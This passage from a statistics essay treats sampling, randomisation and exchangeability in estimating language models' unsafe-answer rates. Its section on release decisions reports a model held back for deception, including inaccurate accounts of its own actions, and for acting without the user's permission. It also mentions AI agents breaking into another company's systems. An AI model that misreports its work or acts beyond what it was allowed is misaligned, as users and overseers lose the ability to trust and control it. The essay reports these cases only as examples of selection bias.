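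Random selection would still justify the design-based standard error, whether or not the language models are related. But the average might not answer the researcher's question. One IBM language model in the data of Laufer and colleagues had 146 derivatives. The original and its derivatives would count 147 times in a frame that lists them all, but only once in a frame of base models. Removing repeated identifiers doesn't solve this, because a quantised copy has its own name. Wu and colleagues found only nine repeated identifiers in the whole repository. The researcher has to decide whether a quantised copy is a separate unit. She could restrict the frame to base models, or make each type of derivative a stratum and report a separate average for each.

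A researcher can't always tell a derivative from an original. Wei and colleagues found a valid record of ancestry for 750,495 of the 2,556,240 models, and some of the rest may be undocumented derivatives. Sources also disagree on how many derivatives a single family has. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, in its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies may be counting different things, so a stratum called "Qwen derivatives" needs a written definition.

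### Leaderboards and short commercial lists

A leaderboard, a public table that ranks language models by their test scores, provides a ready-made sampling frame, but when developers decide whether to enter, it lists only volunteers. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, distinguish three populations in such cases. In their example, an online survey about giving up smoking, these are all young adult smokers, those who visit the websites where the researchers recruit, and those who agree to take part. For a leaderboard, they would be all the language models that people can use, those that meet the technical conditions for entry, and those that someone entered. A random sample from the leaderboard represents only the third population. If developers mostly enter models that they expect to do well, the sample will make the first population look better than it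 is.

Commercial systems pose the opposite problem, because the frame may be so short that sampling makes little sense. A list of the leading systems on sale might have 15 entries. Instead of drawing eight by lot, the researcher can have a program send 5,000 prompts to all 15, which leaves no sampling error. Readers also want results for particular products, and a random draw might omit the one that most people use. With so few units, leaving out a single unusual product could also throw off the estimate.

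The researcher can also test all the leading systems and draw a random sample of the lesser-known ones. Each leading system then has an inclusion probability of 1, so it adds nothing to the sampling variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

### Language models that the researcher cannot test

Some of the selected language models may be unavailable by the time testing starts because the developer has withdrawn them, limited them to approved customers, or closed the researcher's account. Survey statisticians face the same problem, which they call non-response, when people don't answer the telephone. Pew Research reported that response rates in its typical telephone surveys fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 9 per cent in 2012. Elliott and Valliant comment that with response rates this low, a sample that began as random can hardly count as a probability sample of the intended population.

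The bias depends on how many units are missing and how different they are. If the researcher could not test 8 of the 32 language models on the frame, and their average unsafe rate was 20 points higher than that of the other 24, her estimate would on average be 0.25 × 20 = 5 points too low. The 0.91 would not reflect this bias, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

A difference in that direction is plausible because a developer may withdraw a language model after discovering that it gives dangerous answers. The difference could go the other way if a developer restricts access to its newest model, which might also be its safest. The researcher can draw a reserve list in random order and use it to keep the sample at twelve, but the replacements come from models that are still available, so the bias remains. She should report how many of the selected models she could test and why she could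 not test the others, and she can bound the average by assuming extreme rates for the missing ones.

Testing the sample soon after drawing it also helps, because a study that draws its sample in January and tests it in June will lose more language models than one that does both in the same week.

### When fame or access decided

Most studies of language models don't choose their models by lottery, so, as with the original twelve, there are no inclusion probabilities to put into the formulas. The correction that turned 3.51 into 2.78 is also unavailable. It is part of the formula for the variance that a lottery produces, so having tested twelve of 32 models is not enough to justify using it.

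A larger sample doesn't solve this. In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* collected 2.3 million responses, mostly from people with middle or higher incomes. It predicted that Alf Landon would win the US presidential election by a landslide, but he carried only two states.

Elliott and Valliant describe two ways to correct estimates from such samples. One, quasi-randomisation, treats the sample as a random one with unknown inclusion probabilities, and estimates them. The researcher needs reference data that represent the whole population and record the same characteristics as her sample. She combines the two data sets and fits a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts from these characteristics which units belong to her sample. She uses the predictions to estimate each unit's inclusion probability, and weights the unit by one divided by that probability. To get a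 standard error, she resamples the data many times and recalculates the weights each time, because the weights are also estimates.

This works only if every kind of unit had some chance of selection and, among units with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of entering the sample did not depend on the quantity under study. Elliott and Valliant say the second condition is impossible to verify in most applications. It is doubtful for unsafe answers, because a language model can become famous for giving them, which may affect its chance of entering the sample.

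*Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* notes that these corrections rely on a high-quality probability sample as a reference. Language models have an advantage over people here, because a public repository can supply a complete list of its models, with downloads, size and date for nearly every entry, which is better than a sample. The difficulty is with the dozen language models that the researcher tested.

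Suppose her target is a list of 200 language models, 40 popular and 160 not, and eleven of her twelve are popular. The estimated inclusion probabilities are 11/40 for the popular models and 1/160 for the rest, so her single unpopular model gets a weight of 160, or 80 per cent of the total. The weighted average is 43.9 per cent if that model is the one with a rate of 48 per cent, and 14.1 per cent if it is the one with a rate of 10 per cent. If all twelve are popular, the method gives no estimate for the other 160. This example adjusts only for popularity, and a convincing adjustment would need several characteristics.

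The other repair predicts the missing values. The researcher fits a superpopulation model, a statistical model that relates the unsafe rate to known characteristics, and uses it to predict the rate of every language model that she did not test. The estimated total is the sum of the measured rates and the predicted ones:

t̂ = Σ_tested yᵢ + Σ_untested ŷᵢ

Dividing by N gives the average. The method assumes that the same statistical model holds for tested and untested units, and that selection depended only on characteristics that the statistical model includes.

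On the frame of 32, the simplest version predicts that each developer's five untested language models will match the average of its three tested ones: 44 per cent for A, 24 for B, 14 for C and 34 for D. This gives an overall estimate of 29 per cent. If rates vary independently around each developer's average with a variance of 16, the standard error is again 0.91. The arithmetic is the same as for the stratified lottery, but the result now depends on the assumption that the untested models resemble the tested ones. If the researcher chose each developer's three flagship models and the other five are older and had less safety training, all four predictions could be too low.

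For a list that includes other developers, the predictions become guesses, because the twelve rates contain no information about how a fifth developer differs from the first four. Adding characteristics such as size or release date as predictors doesn't help much, because twelve data points are too few to estimate the effects of many characteristics, and models from the same developer often share them.

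Choosing models by a strict rule helps with only part of this. If the researcher tests the twelve most downloaded language models on a list, selection depends only on downloads. Elliott and Valliant accept non-random plans of this type, and cite the US Energy Information Administration, which selects the units with the largest values of a known characteristic. But the researcher would still have to extrapolate the relationship between downloads and unsafe answers to models with far fewer downloads than any she tested.

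Prediction can succeed with enough data. Elliott and Valliant describe a study by Wang and colleagues of the 2012 US presidential election, based on nearly 350,000 users of the Xbox games console. The sample was largely male and white, and its raw results leaned heavily towards Mitt Romney. The adjusted estimates were accurate because the researchers knew each person's party and 2008 vote, which predict voting very well, and because even groups that were rare among Xbox users, such as older women from ethnic minorities, had enough members to analyse. A study of twelve language models has neither advantage. Elliott and Valliant also cite a less encouraging review of 19 studies that compared online volunteers with probability samples. Only one of the studies found consistently equivalent results, and weighting generally did little to reduce the differences.

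Statisticians can also combine the two repairs in a "doubly robust" estimator, which is approximately unbiased if either of its statistical models is correct. With twelve language models, the researcher would have little basis for trusting either statistical model.

She can get a better estimate by drawing twelve more models at random from the other 188 on the list of 200. If she treats the twelve famous language models as certain to be selected, the 24 models together are a probability sample of the whole list. The estimate is (12 × 29 + 188 × the new average)/200. It requires no assumption about why she chose the first twelve, and its standard error will be about 3.2 points if the new rates vary as much as the old ones.

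## When a treatment, not the sample, was randomised

A researcher can also randomise which of her units get a treatment. If she picks eight language models for convenience but draws lots to decide which of them get a new safety fine-tuning, the models are not a random sample. The lottery is still a known random procedure, so it justifies a standard error for the effect of the fine-tuning on those eight models.

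Suppose her units are eight checkpoints, which are saved versions of language models. She fine-tunes four, chosen at random, and leaves the other four alone. Each checkpoint has two *potential outcomes*, its unsafe rates with and without the fine-tuning. This invented table gives both, but she sees only one for each checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Without fine-tuning (%) | With fine-tuning (%) | Effect (points) | What she sees |
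|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 33 | −9 | 42, without |
| 2 | 38 | 33 | −5 | 33, with |
| 3 | 34 | 18 | −16 | 18, with |
| 4 | 30 | 28 | −2 | 30, without |
| 5 | 30 | 12 | −18 | 12, with |
| 6 | 26 | 10 | −16 | 26, without |
| 7 | 22 | 17 | −5 | 22, without |
| 8 | 18 | 9 | −9 | 9, with |

The four fine-tuned checkpoints average 18 per cent and the other four average 30, so she estimates an effect of −12 points. The true average of the eight effects is −10.

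Nobody can observe the same unit's outcomes both with and without a treatment, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Researchers usually estimate the average effect instead. This is the average outcome with the treatment minus the average outcome without it, and the two averages can be estimated from different units. Michler and Josephson (2021), in *Recent Developments in Inference*, compare causal inference with survey sampling and treat both as problems of missing data. The missing data are the unselected units in a survey and each included unit's other outcome in an experiment.

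### Descriptive and causal estimands

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2020), in *Sampling-Based versus Design-Based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, ask what a standard error could mean when the data cover all 50 US states. Their answer depends on the type of estimand. A *descriptive estimand* is one we would know for certain if we saw the actual outcome of every unit in the population. A *causal estimand* also depends on outcomes that did not happen.

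The −12 is descriptive, since the fine-tuned checkpoints among the eight average 12 points less than the others. If the eight are the whole population, its standard error is zero, apart from measurement error. The −10 is a causal effect, and she can't calculate it even though she has tested every checkpoint, because half of the numbers it depends on are missing.

Her estimate of it also depends on the lottery. She would have found a difference of −24 points if the lottery had picked checkpoints 5 to 8 for fine-tuning, but +4 if it had picked checkpoints 1 to 4, and she might then have concluded that the fine-tuning does harm. The checkpoints and their potential outcomes are the same in both cases, so this uncertainty remains even when a study includes every unit.

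### The standard error for eight checkpoints

Abadie and colleagues give the variance of the difference between the two averages as

S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀ − S_θ²/n

They credit the formula to Neyman, who derived it in 1923, eleven years before his paper on sampling. Unlike in the sampling formulas above, n is the size of the whole population, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of units tested with and without the treatment. Here n is 8, and N₁ and N₀ are both 4.

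S₁² is the variance of the eight rates with fine-tuning, S₀² is the variance of the eight rates without it, and S_θ² is the variance of the eight effects. (The divisor is again n − 1.) In the table they are 100, 64 and 36. The variance is therefore

100/4 + 64/4 − 36/8 = 25 + 16 − 4.5 = 36.5

and the standard error is its square root, 6.04 points.

The last term is there because the two groups come from one set of checkpoints. When random assignment puts a checkpoint with high rates into the fine-tuned group, that group's average goes up and the other group's average goes down, so the two errors add together in the estimated difference. They add most when every checkpoint is as far above or below the average with fine-tuning as without it. All the effects are then the same and S_θ² is zero, so the formula subtracts nothing, whereas it subtracts more as the effects vary more.

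The researcher can't estimate S_θ² because it depends on the difference between two outcomes of the same checkpoint, and she never sees both. Most researchers drop the term, which leaves 25 + 16 = 41 and a standard error of 6.40. This is conservative, meaning that the estimated variance is on average at least as large as the true variance. She doesn't know S₁² and S₀² either, but she can estimate them from the four rates in each group. Her estimates are 114 and 74.7, so she would report a standard error of 6.87. Over all possible lotteries, her estimated variance would average 41.

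She can recover a little of the lost term with either of two bounds, though neither lowers the standard error much here. As *Sharp Bounds on the Variance of General Regression Adjustment in Randomized Experiments* (2024) recounts, Neyman derived a less conservative bound. If the standard deviations with and without the treatment are 10 and 8, the effects cannot all be equal, and their variance must be at least (10 − 8)² = 4. This lowers the standard error from 6.40 to 6.36. Aronow, Green and Lee's *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) uses the whole distribution of outcomes. The smallest possible S_θ² comes from matching the highest rate with the highest, the second with the second, and so on. For the full lists in the table, this gives an S_θ² of 10.9 and a standard error of 6.30.

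The gain can be larger when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose that each checkpoint passes or fails a safety audit, and that one of the four fine-tuned checkpoints fails, against three of the other four. The estimated average effect is −0.5, but each checkpoint's effect must be −1, 0 or 1, so the effects must vary. *A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (2015) uses this to subtract |τ̂|(1 − |τ̂|)/(N − 1) from the estimated variance, where τ̂ is the estimated average effect and N is the number of units in the experiment. In this example, the standard error falls from 0.35 to 0.30.

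### A randomisation test

A confidence interval built from 6.87 would rely on an approximately normal distribution, which is doubtful with four checkpoints in each group. A randomisation test avoids this assumption because it relies only on the random assignment of the treatment.

1. Assume that the fine-tuning had no effect on any of the eight checkpoints. Each would then have had the same rate whatever the lottery decided, so the researcher can fill in every missing outcome.
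2. List every way of choosing four checkpoints from eight. There are 70.
3. For each one, calculate the difference that she would have found.
4. Count how many of these differences are at least as low as the actual −12, and divide by 70.

Five of the 70 possible assignments, including the actual one, give a difference at least as large as the one observed, so the one-sided p-value is 5/70, or about 0.07. The smallest possible p-value, if all four fine-tuned checkpoints had lower rates than all four of the others, is 1/70, or about 0.014, so no result from this experiment could reach a threshold of 0.01. With six checkpoints, three in each group, there are only 20 assignments and the smallest p-value is 0.05. Ronald Fisher's well-known 1935 illustration of such a test also had eight units, cups of tea, which were used to test a woman's claim that she could taste whether the milk had gone in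 first.

The first step assumes that the fine-tuning had no effect on any checkpoint, so a small p-value is evidence that the fine-tuning changed at least one of them. This assumption can be false even when the average effect is zero, as it would be if the fine-tuning made four checkpoints safer and four less safe by the same amount.

### Which checkpoints the result covers

Random assignment of the treatment justifies a claim about these eight checkpoints. Abadie and colleagues separate two conditions that researchers often conflate. *Internal validity* means that the estimate is right on average for the units in the study, and random assignment ensures it however the researcher selected those units. *External validity* means that the average effect in the study is right on average for a larger population, and it requires random sampling from that population. Estimating the effect in the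 larger population requires both.

If the eight were a random sample from a list of 80 checkpoints with the same variances, the last term would shrink to 36/80 and the standard error would be 6.37. With an unlimited population, the term would disappear and the standard error would be 6.40, the same as the conservative figure for the eight. That figure is therefore correct for a very large population, but only if the researcher drew the eight from it at random. If she took them from her own laboratory's servers, she can't use this match to extend her claim beyond those eight.

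Abadie and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an economist has data on every shopping trip to one supermarket in one week. They think it is a stretch to call this a random sample of anything, and they see no way to quantify the resulting uncertainty without data from other weeks or other supermarkets. They recommend estimating the effect for the units in the study and saying clearly that this is the estimand. I expect most experiments on language models are in this position. The random assignment supports the claim that fine-tuning lowered the average unsafe rate of these eight checkpoints by 12 points, with a standard error of 6.9, but another argument is needed to claim that safety fine-tuning lowers unsafe rates by 12 points in general.

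### Copying the checkpoints

Holland illustrates the fundamental problem with a pupil who can spend a year on a new arithmetic course or on the standard one, but not both. In his contrasting example, someone who flicks a light switch on and off may reasonably believe she has seen both outcomes for the same room, provided the light has not been flickering for other reasons. Holland calls this the scientific solution, which assumes that the unit is the same on both occasions. He adds that a scientist can never be absolutely certain of this.

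With language models, the assumption is unusually safe. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, are stored in a file that the researcher can copy, and she can confirm that the two copies are identical. She can then fine-tune one copy of each checkpoint and leave the other unchanged. This lets her see every number in the table, including the eight effects, and calculate their average of −10 rather than estimate it. The 6.04 no longer applies, because it measured the consequences of seeing only half of the table.

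Any further training might change a checkpoint's unsafe rate, so she may get a better comparison by fine-tuning the second copy for just as long on harmless text unrelated to safety.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) applies this idea to the early training of language models. The study starts twin training runs from identical parents and adds one row of data to one twin, so any later difference must come from that row. Its 32 runs also show that copying doesn't stop researchers from choosing the comparison after seeing the results. The study fixed its comparison, measure and test before any confirmatory runs existed, but it discloses that it changed its interpretation of the comparison once the result was known.

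Random assignment is still useful when the researcher has two copies of each checkpoint. The copies may run on different machines, or she may test one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. She can toss a coin within each pair to decide which copy gets the fine-tuning, and with eight pairs there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assignments. If the fine-tuning had no effect, each pair's difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. All eight effects in the table are negative, so only one of the 256 patterns gives an average as low as −10, and the one-sided p-value is 1/256, or about 0.004. The same eight checkpoints gave a p-value of 0.07 when she observed only one outcome for each.

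The standard analysis, a paired t-test on the eight differences, gives a standard error of √(36/8), or 2.12 points. This treats the eight effects as draws from a wider population of checkpoints, an assumption that copying does not justify. For a claim about only these eight, it counts real differences between checkpoints as error. The remaining uncertainty depends on the treatment.

#### Changing the prompt

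Suppose the treatment is a new system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's message) with the same effects as in the table. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so each checkpoint can answer under both prompts, in either order, without the first test affecting the second. The only uncertainty then comes from the responses. With 5,000 independent responses for each of the sixteen rates, the standard error of the average effect is 0.30 points, about a twentieth of 6.04.

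*Bias Cascade* (2026), which uses language models to simulate social experiments, sets out rules for such comparisons. The conditions may differ only in the treatment, and paired runs start from the same random seed. The seed controls only the initial set-up, and the responses still vary independently, so the study estimates effects from averages over repeated runs. It also warns against holding fixed anything the treatment changes. If a penalty works by changing what the simulated participants say, forcing them to say the same thing in both conditions would remove the effect. When several simulated people interact, the whole group is one unit, so a hundred conversations with ten participants each give 100 units, not 1,000.

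*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) describes a way to have different language models generate responses using the same random numbers. If the responses then vary together, some of the noise cancels in the difference between models. But when judges compare responses from more than two models in pairs, using shared rather than independent random numbers can change the ranking, even with unlimited samples. A paper should therefore state which method it used.

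A researcher can't copy or inspect the weights of a commercial language model, so the company may change it without her knowing. If she tests the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Thursday, the system may have changed in between. Randomly mixing the two prompts within one session guards against this.

#### Changing the training

Each fine-tuning run has its own random seed, so the same checkpoint, fine-tuned again on the same data in a different order, could end up at 15 per cent instead of 12. The "with" column therefore contains only one of many possible values for each checkpoint. We can see from a pair of twins what the treatment did in that run, but not how much the effect would vary with the seed. The 0.30 leaves out this variation, so it is too small for a claim about the fine-tuning method, even if the claim covers only these eight checkpoints.

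### When nobody assigned the attribute

Many papers compare released language models by an attribute, such as whether the developer has published the weights. Suppose that in the twelve-model example developers A and D publish theirs and developers B and C do not. The six open models average 39 per cent unsafe answers and the six closed models 19 per cent. The 20-point difference has no sampling error as a description of these twelve models, but most readers will want to know whether openness caused it.

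The conservative formula gives a standard error of 3.78 if we assume that a lottery picked six of the twelve language models to be open. That lottery has 924 possible results, and because the six open models have the six highest rates, a randomisation test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/924. If we assume instead that each developer has one policy for all its models, the lottery picks two of the four developers. It then has only six possible results, the p-value is 1/6, and the standard error is 7.07. Both calculations use the same twelve rates, and since no lottery took place, we can't tell from the data which is right.

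Abadie and colleagues make an assumption of this kind about US states. In an earlier version of their article, *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (2017), the treatment is a state minimum wage above the federal one, and the outcome is average earnings. They treat the minimum wage as a policy that could have been different, and in their simplest example every set of states of a given size was equally likely to have the higher one. But legislatures choose minimum wages, and they may consider local earnings when they do. The assumption gives the standard error a clear meaning, which an undefined superpopulation does not, but it doesn't make the estimate unbiased. Their general method lets the chance of treatment depend on recorded characteristics of each state, but it still fails if legislatures also responded to relevant factors that nobody recorded.

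For open weights, even the treatment is unclear. If it is the act of publication, its effect on the unsafe rate of the original weights is exactly zero, because publishing a file doesn't change its contents. The 20 points must then come from other differences between the developers. If the treatment is an early decision to publish, it could affect how the developer trains the language model, and so the unsafe rate. To see both outcomes, we would need the same developer to build the same product under two policies. Copying a finished file wouldn't be enough, because the file was trained under only one of them.

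*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) tests the difference between selecting training texts that happen to have a property and intervening to give them that property. The study creates artificial languages from simple random generators, produces training texts from each generator, and trains a language model on each text. It uses selection for some comparisons and intervention for others. Some generators produce texts with the property more often than others, so under selection a difference in how well the language models learn may come from the generator. Comparing released language models by openness is the same kind of selection, with developers in place of generators.

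Statisticians have tried to extend design-based inference to treatments that no one randomised. One approach, similar to quasi-randomisation for samples, estimates each unit's chance of treatment and then treats the estimates as if they were the known chances. Heng, Shen and Guo (2026), in *Propensity Score Propagation*, warn that this can understate the uncertainty considerably. They generate many plausible sets of chances, calculate a confidence interval from each, and report the range that covers all the intervals. Their method needs enough data to estimate the chances, and four developers, each entirely open or entirely closed, provide almost none.

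*Design-Based Uncertainty for Quasi-Experiments* (2020) shows that unequal chances of treatment also typically make the usual formula overstate the variance, even if the treatment has the same effect on every unit. The researcher's standard error of 3.78 is therefore probably conservative, but only as a measure of how much the estimate would vary over repeated assignments. If cautious developers tend both to keep their weights private and to train more carefully for safety, the estimate would be wrong on average, and a larger standard error would not correct that.

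## Whether engineered models can be treated as draws from a process

A researcher who neither sampled her language models at random nor randomly assigned them a treatment can justify the 3.51 only by treating the twelve rates as draws from a process that might have produced others. The serious problems with this approach are how developers decide what to release, how much each product depends on the last, and how quickly development methods change. Many readers find the approach absurd because companies design these products on purpose, test them and change what they don't like, but deliberate design is a weak objection on its own.

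### Fisher's three steps

According to Sterba, Fisher accepted that a nonrandom sample gives no statistical basis for conclusions about a particular finite population. But he held that such a sample can still support conclusions about an infinite population if the researcher takes three steps.

1. She writes down a statistical model, such as Yᵢ = μ + εᵢ.
2. She gives the deviations εᵢ a distribution, such as independent normal draws.
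3. She conditions on whatever made the selection uneven, by adding it to the statistical model. She can stop when nothing she knows distinguishes her twelve rates from any other twelve that the statistical model could generate.

Sterba used simulations to show the effect of skipping the third step. In one, the units came from four strata that correlated at 0.50 with the outcome. Leaving the strata out of the analysis made the standard error of the intercept 49 per cent too large. In another, the units came in clusters, and units in the same cluster had a correlation of only 0.15. Leaving the clusters out made the standard error 55 per cent too small. So if the researcher ignores which developer made which language model, her 3.51 is too large for a claim about these four developers, where developers are strata, and too small for a claim about developers in general, where they are clusters.

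The bias from uneven selection depends on what drives the selection. Suppose larger language models were more likely to enter the study, and the statistical model includes size as a predictor. Sterba's simulations show no bias in this case. But when units are selected on the outcome itself, the estimates of both the intercept and the slope are biased, and adding predictors does not fix this. The researcher then needs a truncated regression, which models the selection cut-off explicitly.

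### Exchangeability and deliberate design

The researcher can start by assuming that the language models are exchangeable, which only requires that relabelling them would leave her probabilities unchanged. Calling them independent draws from a common distribution sounds like a claim about physical randomness, which would be implausible for commercial products.

O'Neill gets from there to independent draws with a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Take an endless sequence of exchangeable values, and let F(y) be the share of them, in the long run, that are no larger than y. The theorem states that

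P(Y₁ ≤ y₁, …, Yₙ ≤ yₙ) = E[F(y₁) × … × F(yₙ)]

where the expectation runs over everything that F could be. If she knew F, the probabilities would simply multiply, as they do for independent draws. So exchangeable values behave as if they arose in two stages, in which something first settled F and each value was then an independent draw from it. Given F, the familiar calculation applies and leads to 3.51. Nobody has to have held a lottery, and F needn't correspond to any machine or mechanism.

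Deliberate design therefore doesn't rule out exchangeability. Suppose the researcher receives the twelve rates in a file, numbered 1 to 12 without names. The engineers behind number 7 could perhaps explain why it gives fewer unsafe answers than number 2. She can't, and before opening the file she had no reason to expect a higher rate from either. Her probabilities for the rates would be the same however the models were numbered. Test designers have long treated exam candidates as draws from a population, even though candidates also prepare deliberately.

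The theorem requires that the sequence could go on forever. Suppose that two developers divide a market so that one sells a strict language model and the other a permissive one, and the researcher doesn't know which is which. The two models' rates are exchangeable for her, but if one is high the other must be low. An endless sequence can't have every pair related in this way, because among any three models at least two would have to be of the same kind. For the strict and permissive pair, the usual formula would overstate the uncertainty about the average.

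The sequence must also contain the language models she wants to draw conclusions about. She may have no reason to treat her twelve models differently from one another, but still know that all of them are famous. An obscure thirteenth model is then not exchangeable with them, and the theorem doesn't connect its rate to theirs.

Exchangeability also depends on what the analyst knows, and the researcher knows the developers' names. There are 15,400 ways to divide twelve rates into four groups of three. In the actual division, developer C has the three lowest rates, B the next three, D the next three and A the three highest, and no other division produces groups as tight. If the names carried no information, the chance of this would be 1 in 15,400. Someone who had seen developer A's 40 and 44 would reasonably expect its next product to be closer to 42 than to 29. An engineer at one of the companies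 would know still more, and would have no reason to accept a standard error that rests on the researcher's ignorance.

### The charge of circularity

Berk and Freedman object more strongly, concluding that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." In their example, a researcher has data on the women living in one shelter for victims of domestic violence. She could treat those women as the whole population, or as if they were a random sample of the residents of all shelters in the area over the past year. As a last resort, she could treat them as a random sample of all the residents that "the social processes" behind shelter use could have produced. Berk and Freedman argue that nobody could study this last population, even with unlimited time and money. Its definition is also circular, because it is whatever population would make the sample random.

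A researcher who defines the process by the models she tested is reasoning in a circle, and her claims about the process cannot be shown to be wrong. If she tests twelve famous language models, for example, the process becomes one that produces famous language models. No sample could then be unrepresentative, no later measurement could contradict her, and nobody could check the error rate of her 95 per cent interval.

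Berk and Freedman find the same problem in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Some analysts treat the studies as a random sample from a population of possible studies. Berk and Freedman ask which studies that population includes and, if it includes all possible studies, what that assumes about government spending in some future year. A population of all possible language models raises similar questions about chip prices and the law on training data. Berk and Freedman add that studies influence one another, since researchers read the same papers, train each other's students and apply to the same funders. Much of this also applies to the people who build language models.

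Berk and Freedman show with an example how much a modest dependence can matter. Probation officers meet people who are serving a sentence outside prison, and report some of them for breaking the rules. Suppose that after making a report, an officer reports the next person with probability 0.50, and after not making one, with probability only 0.10. In 100 cases with 17 reports, the usual standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83/100), or 0.038. The correct value, which they found by simulation, is 0.058.

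The difference arises because neighbouring cases in this example have a correlation of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. In a long sequence of this type, that correlation multiplies the standard error by √((1 + 0.40)/(1 − 0.40)), or 1.53, so the 100 cases give about as much information as 43 independent ones. In a second version, the officer recalls one of the last four cases at random instead of the latest. The correct standard error rises to 0.062, but the correlation between neighbours falls to about 0.12, so an analyst would probably not notice it. Correlation is much harder to detect with twelve language models. An estimate from twelve values in order has a standard error of roughly 1/√12, or 0.29, so even a correlation of 0.40 would be hard to tell from zero.

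Berk and Freedman are right that the researcher has to explain how the process works and why it resembles random sampling. They go too far if they mean that no process could meet this requirement. A developer that trains a model again with the same recipe and a new random seed is sampling from a real population, in the sense that anyone with the recipe and enough computing power can produce more members of it. De Finetti's theorem also allows the researcher to defend exchangeability, which is a more specific assumption than "random sampling". But she must be able to give reasons for judging that exchangeability holds, and those reasons have to concern the language models she is making claims about.

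### What has to hold

For the 3.51, or any corrected version of it, to describe the uncertainty about a process, four things have to be true.

1. The tested and untested language models come from a common process, with one distribution of unsafe rates.
2. The researcher knows how the rates depend on one another, and her statistical model includes that dependence.
3. Among language models with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of entering the study is unrelated to the unsafe rate.
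4. If the claim extends to future language models, they will come from the same process.

A common process is hard to find even within one company. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI attributes the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred behaviour. The two models therefore came from different training recipes. The researcher can reply that changing the recipe is part of what developers do, and define the process as "what these companies do to make a language model". That definition satisfies the condition, but it makes each draw a whole recipe, and the twelve products may include only a few separate recipes. It also invites the charge of circularity again unless she says which future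 recipes would fall outside it.

Language models in the same family share data and code, and developers copy from each other. This dependence tends to make rates alike. Developers also react to bad results. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it has since trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. If a bad result with one model leads the developer to make the next one stricter, the rates of successive models will tend to differ. Berk and Freedman note that negative dependence of this sort makes the usual standard error too large, whereas sharing makes it too small. A researcher who knows that both kinds of dependence are present, but not how strong either is, can't tell whether 3.51 is too large or too small.

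### Release decisions

The condition on selection fails in a way that outsiders can rarely measure. On 28 September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the language model had shown more deception than its predecessor, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done, and had gone ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it had improved in other respects, such as persisting with difficult tasks. Nearly two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

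A researcher who samples OpenAI's public products can find GPT-6.2 but not GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 is absent because of its behaviour in safety tests, which is close to what she wants to measure.

To see the consequence, suppose that unsafe rates before release are normal with mean 30 and standard deviation 12, and that developers release only the language models below 35 per cent. (This cut-off is invented for the calculation, and is not the rule behind the twelve-model example, where four of the rates exceed 35.) The cut-off lies (35 − 30)/12 = 0.417 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the released ones is

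30 − 12 × φ(0.417)/Φ(0.417) = 30 − 12 × 0.366/0.662 = 23.4 per cent

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point and Φ is the area to its left. Developers release about 66 per cent of what they train, and the released language models are on average 6.6 points safer than the process that produced them. The result is the same if a developer replaces each rejected version with a new attempt and stops when one passes, provided that each attempt is a fresh draw.

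Standard errors don't measure this gap. Cutting off the upper part of the distribution also lowers the standard deviation of the rates from 12 to 8.2. A study of twelve released language models would typically report a standard error of 2.4 and an interval from about 18 to 29 per cent, which doesn't contain 30. With 48 released language models, the standard error would be 1.2, and the interval would be narrower but still centred near 23.4.

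Whether this is a bias depends on the estimand. If the researcher wants to know how often the language models that people can use give unsafe answers, or what developers will release in future under the same rule, 23.4 is the right answer and the unreleased models are irrelevant. If she wants to know what current training methods produce, the answer is 30 and her estimate is 6.6 points too low. Someone who argues from public products that modern training makes language models safe is making a claim about training methods, but testing after training may account for part of the result.

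The size of the bias also depends on how closely the developer's tests match the researcher's. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 back over deception and unauthorised actions, which are different from giving unsafe answers to dangerous requests. If the developer applies the same cut-off to a score that correlates 0.5 with the unsafe rate, and both are normally distributed, the gap halves to 3.3 points. If the correlation is negative, as it might be if stricter models are also less honest about what they have done, the released models will be less safe on her test than the average of all the models trained.

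Truncated regression could in principle recover the 30. But even if the rates were exactly normal and the researcher knew that the cut-off was 35, her estimate from twelve released language models would have a standard error of 10.7 points by the large-sample formula, compared with 3.5 from twelve unselected ones. She would need about 115 released models to match that precision, because she has to infer the missing upper part of the distribution from the shape of the rest. In practice she doesn't know the cut-off, and the news about GPT-6.1 doesn't include it. That one reported case proves that developers sometimes hold back a language model, but she can't infer from it whether they hold back one in three or one in fifty. Developers could settle this by publishing how many finished versions they rejected and the test results for those versions.

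### Change over time

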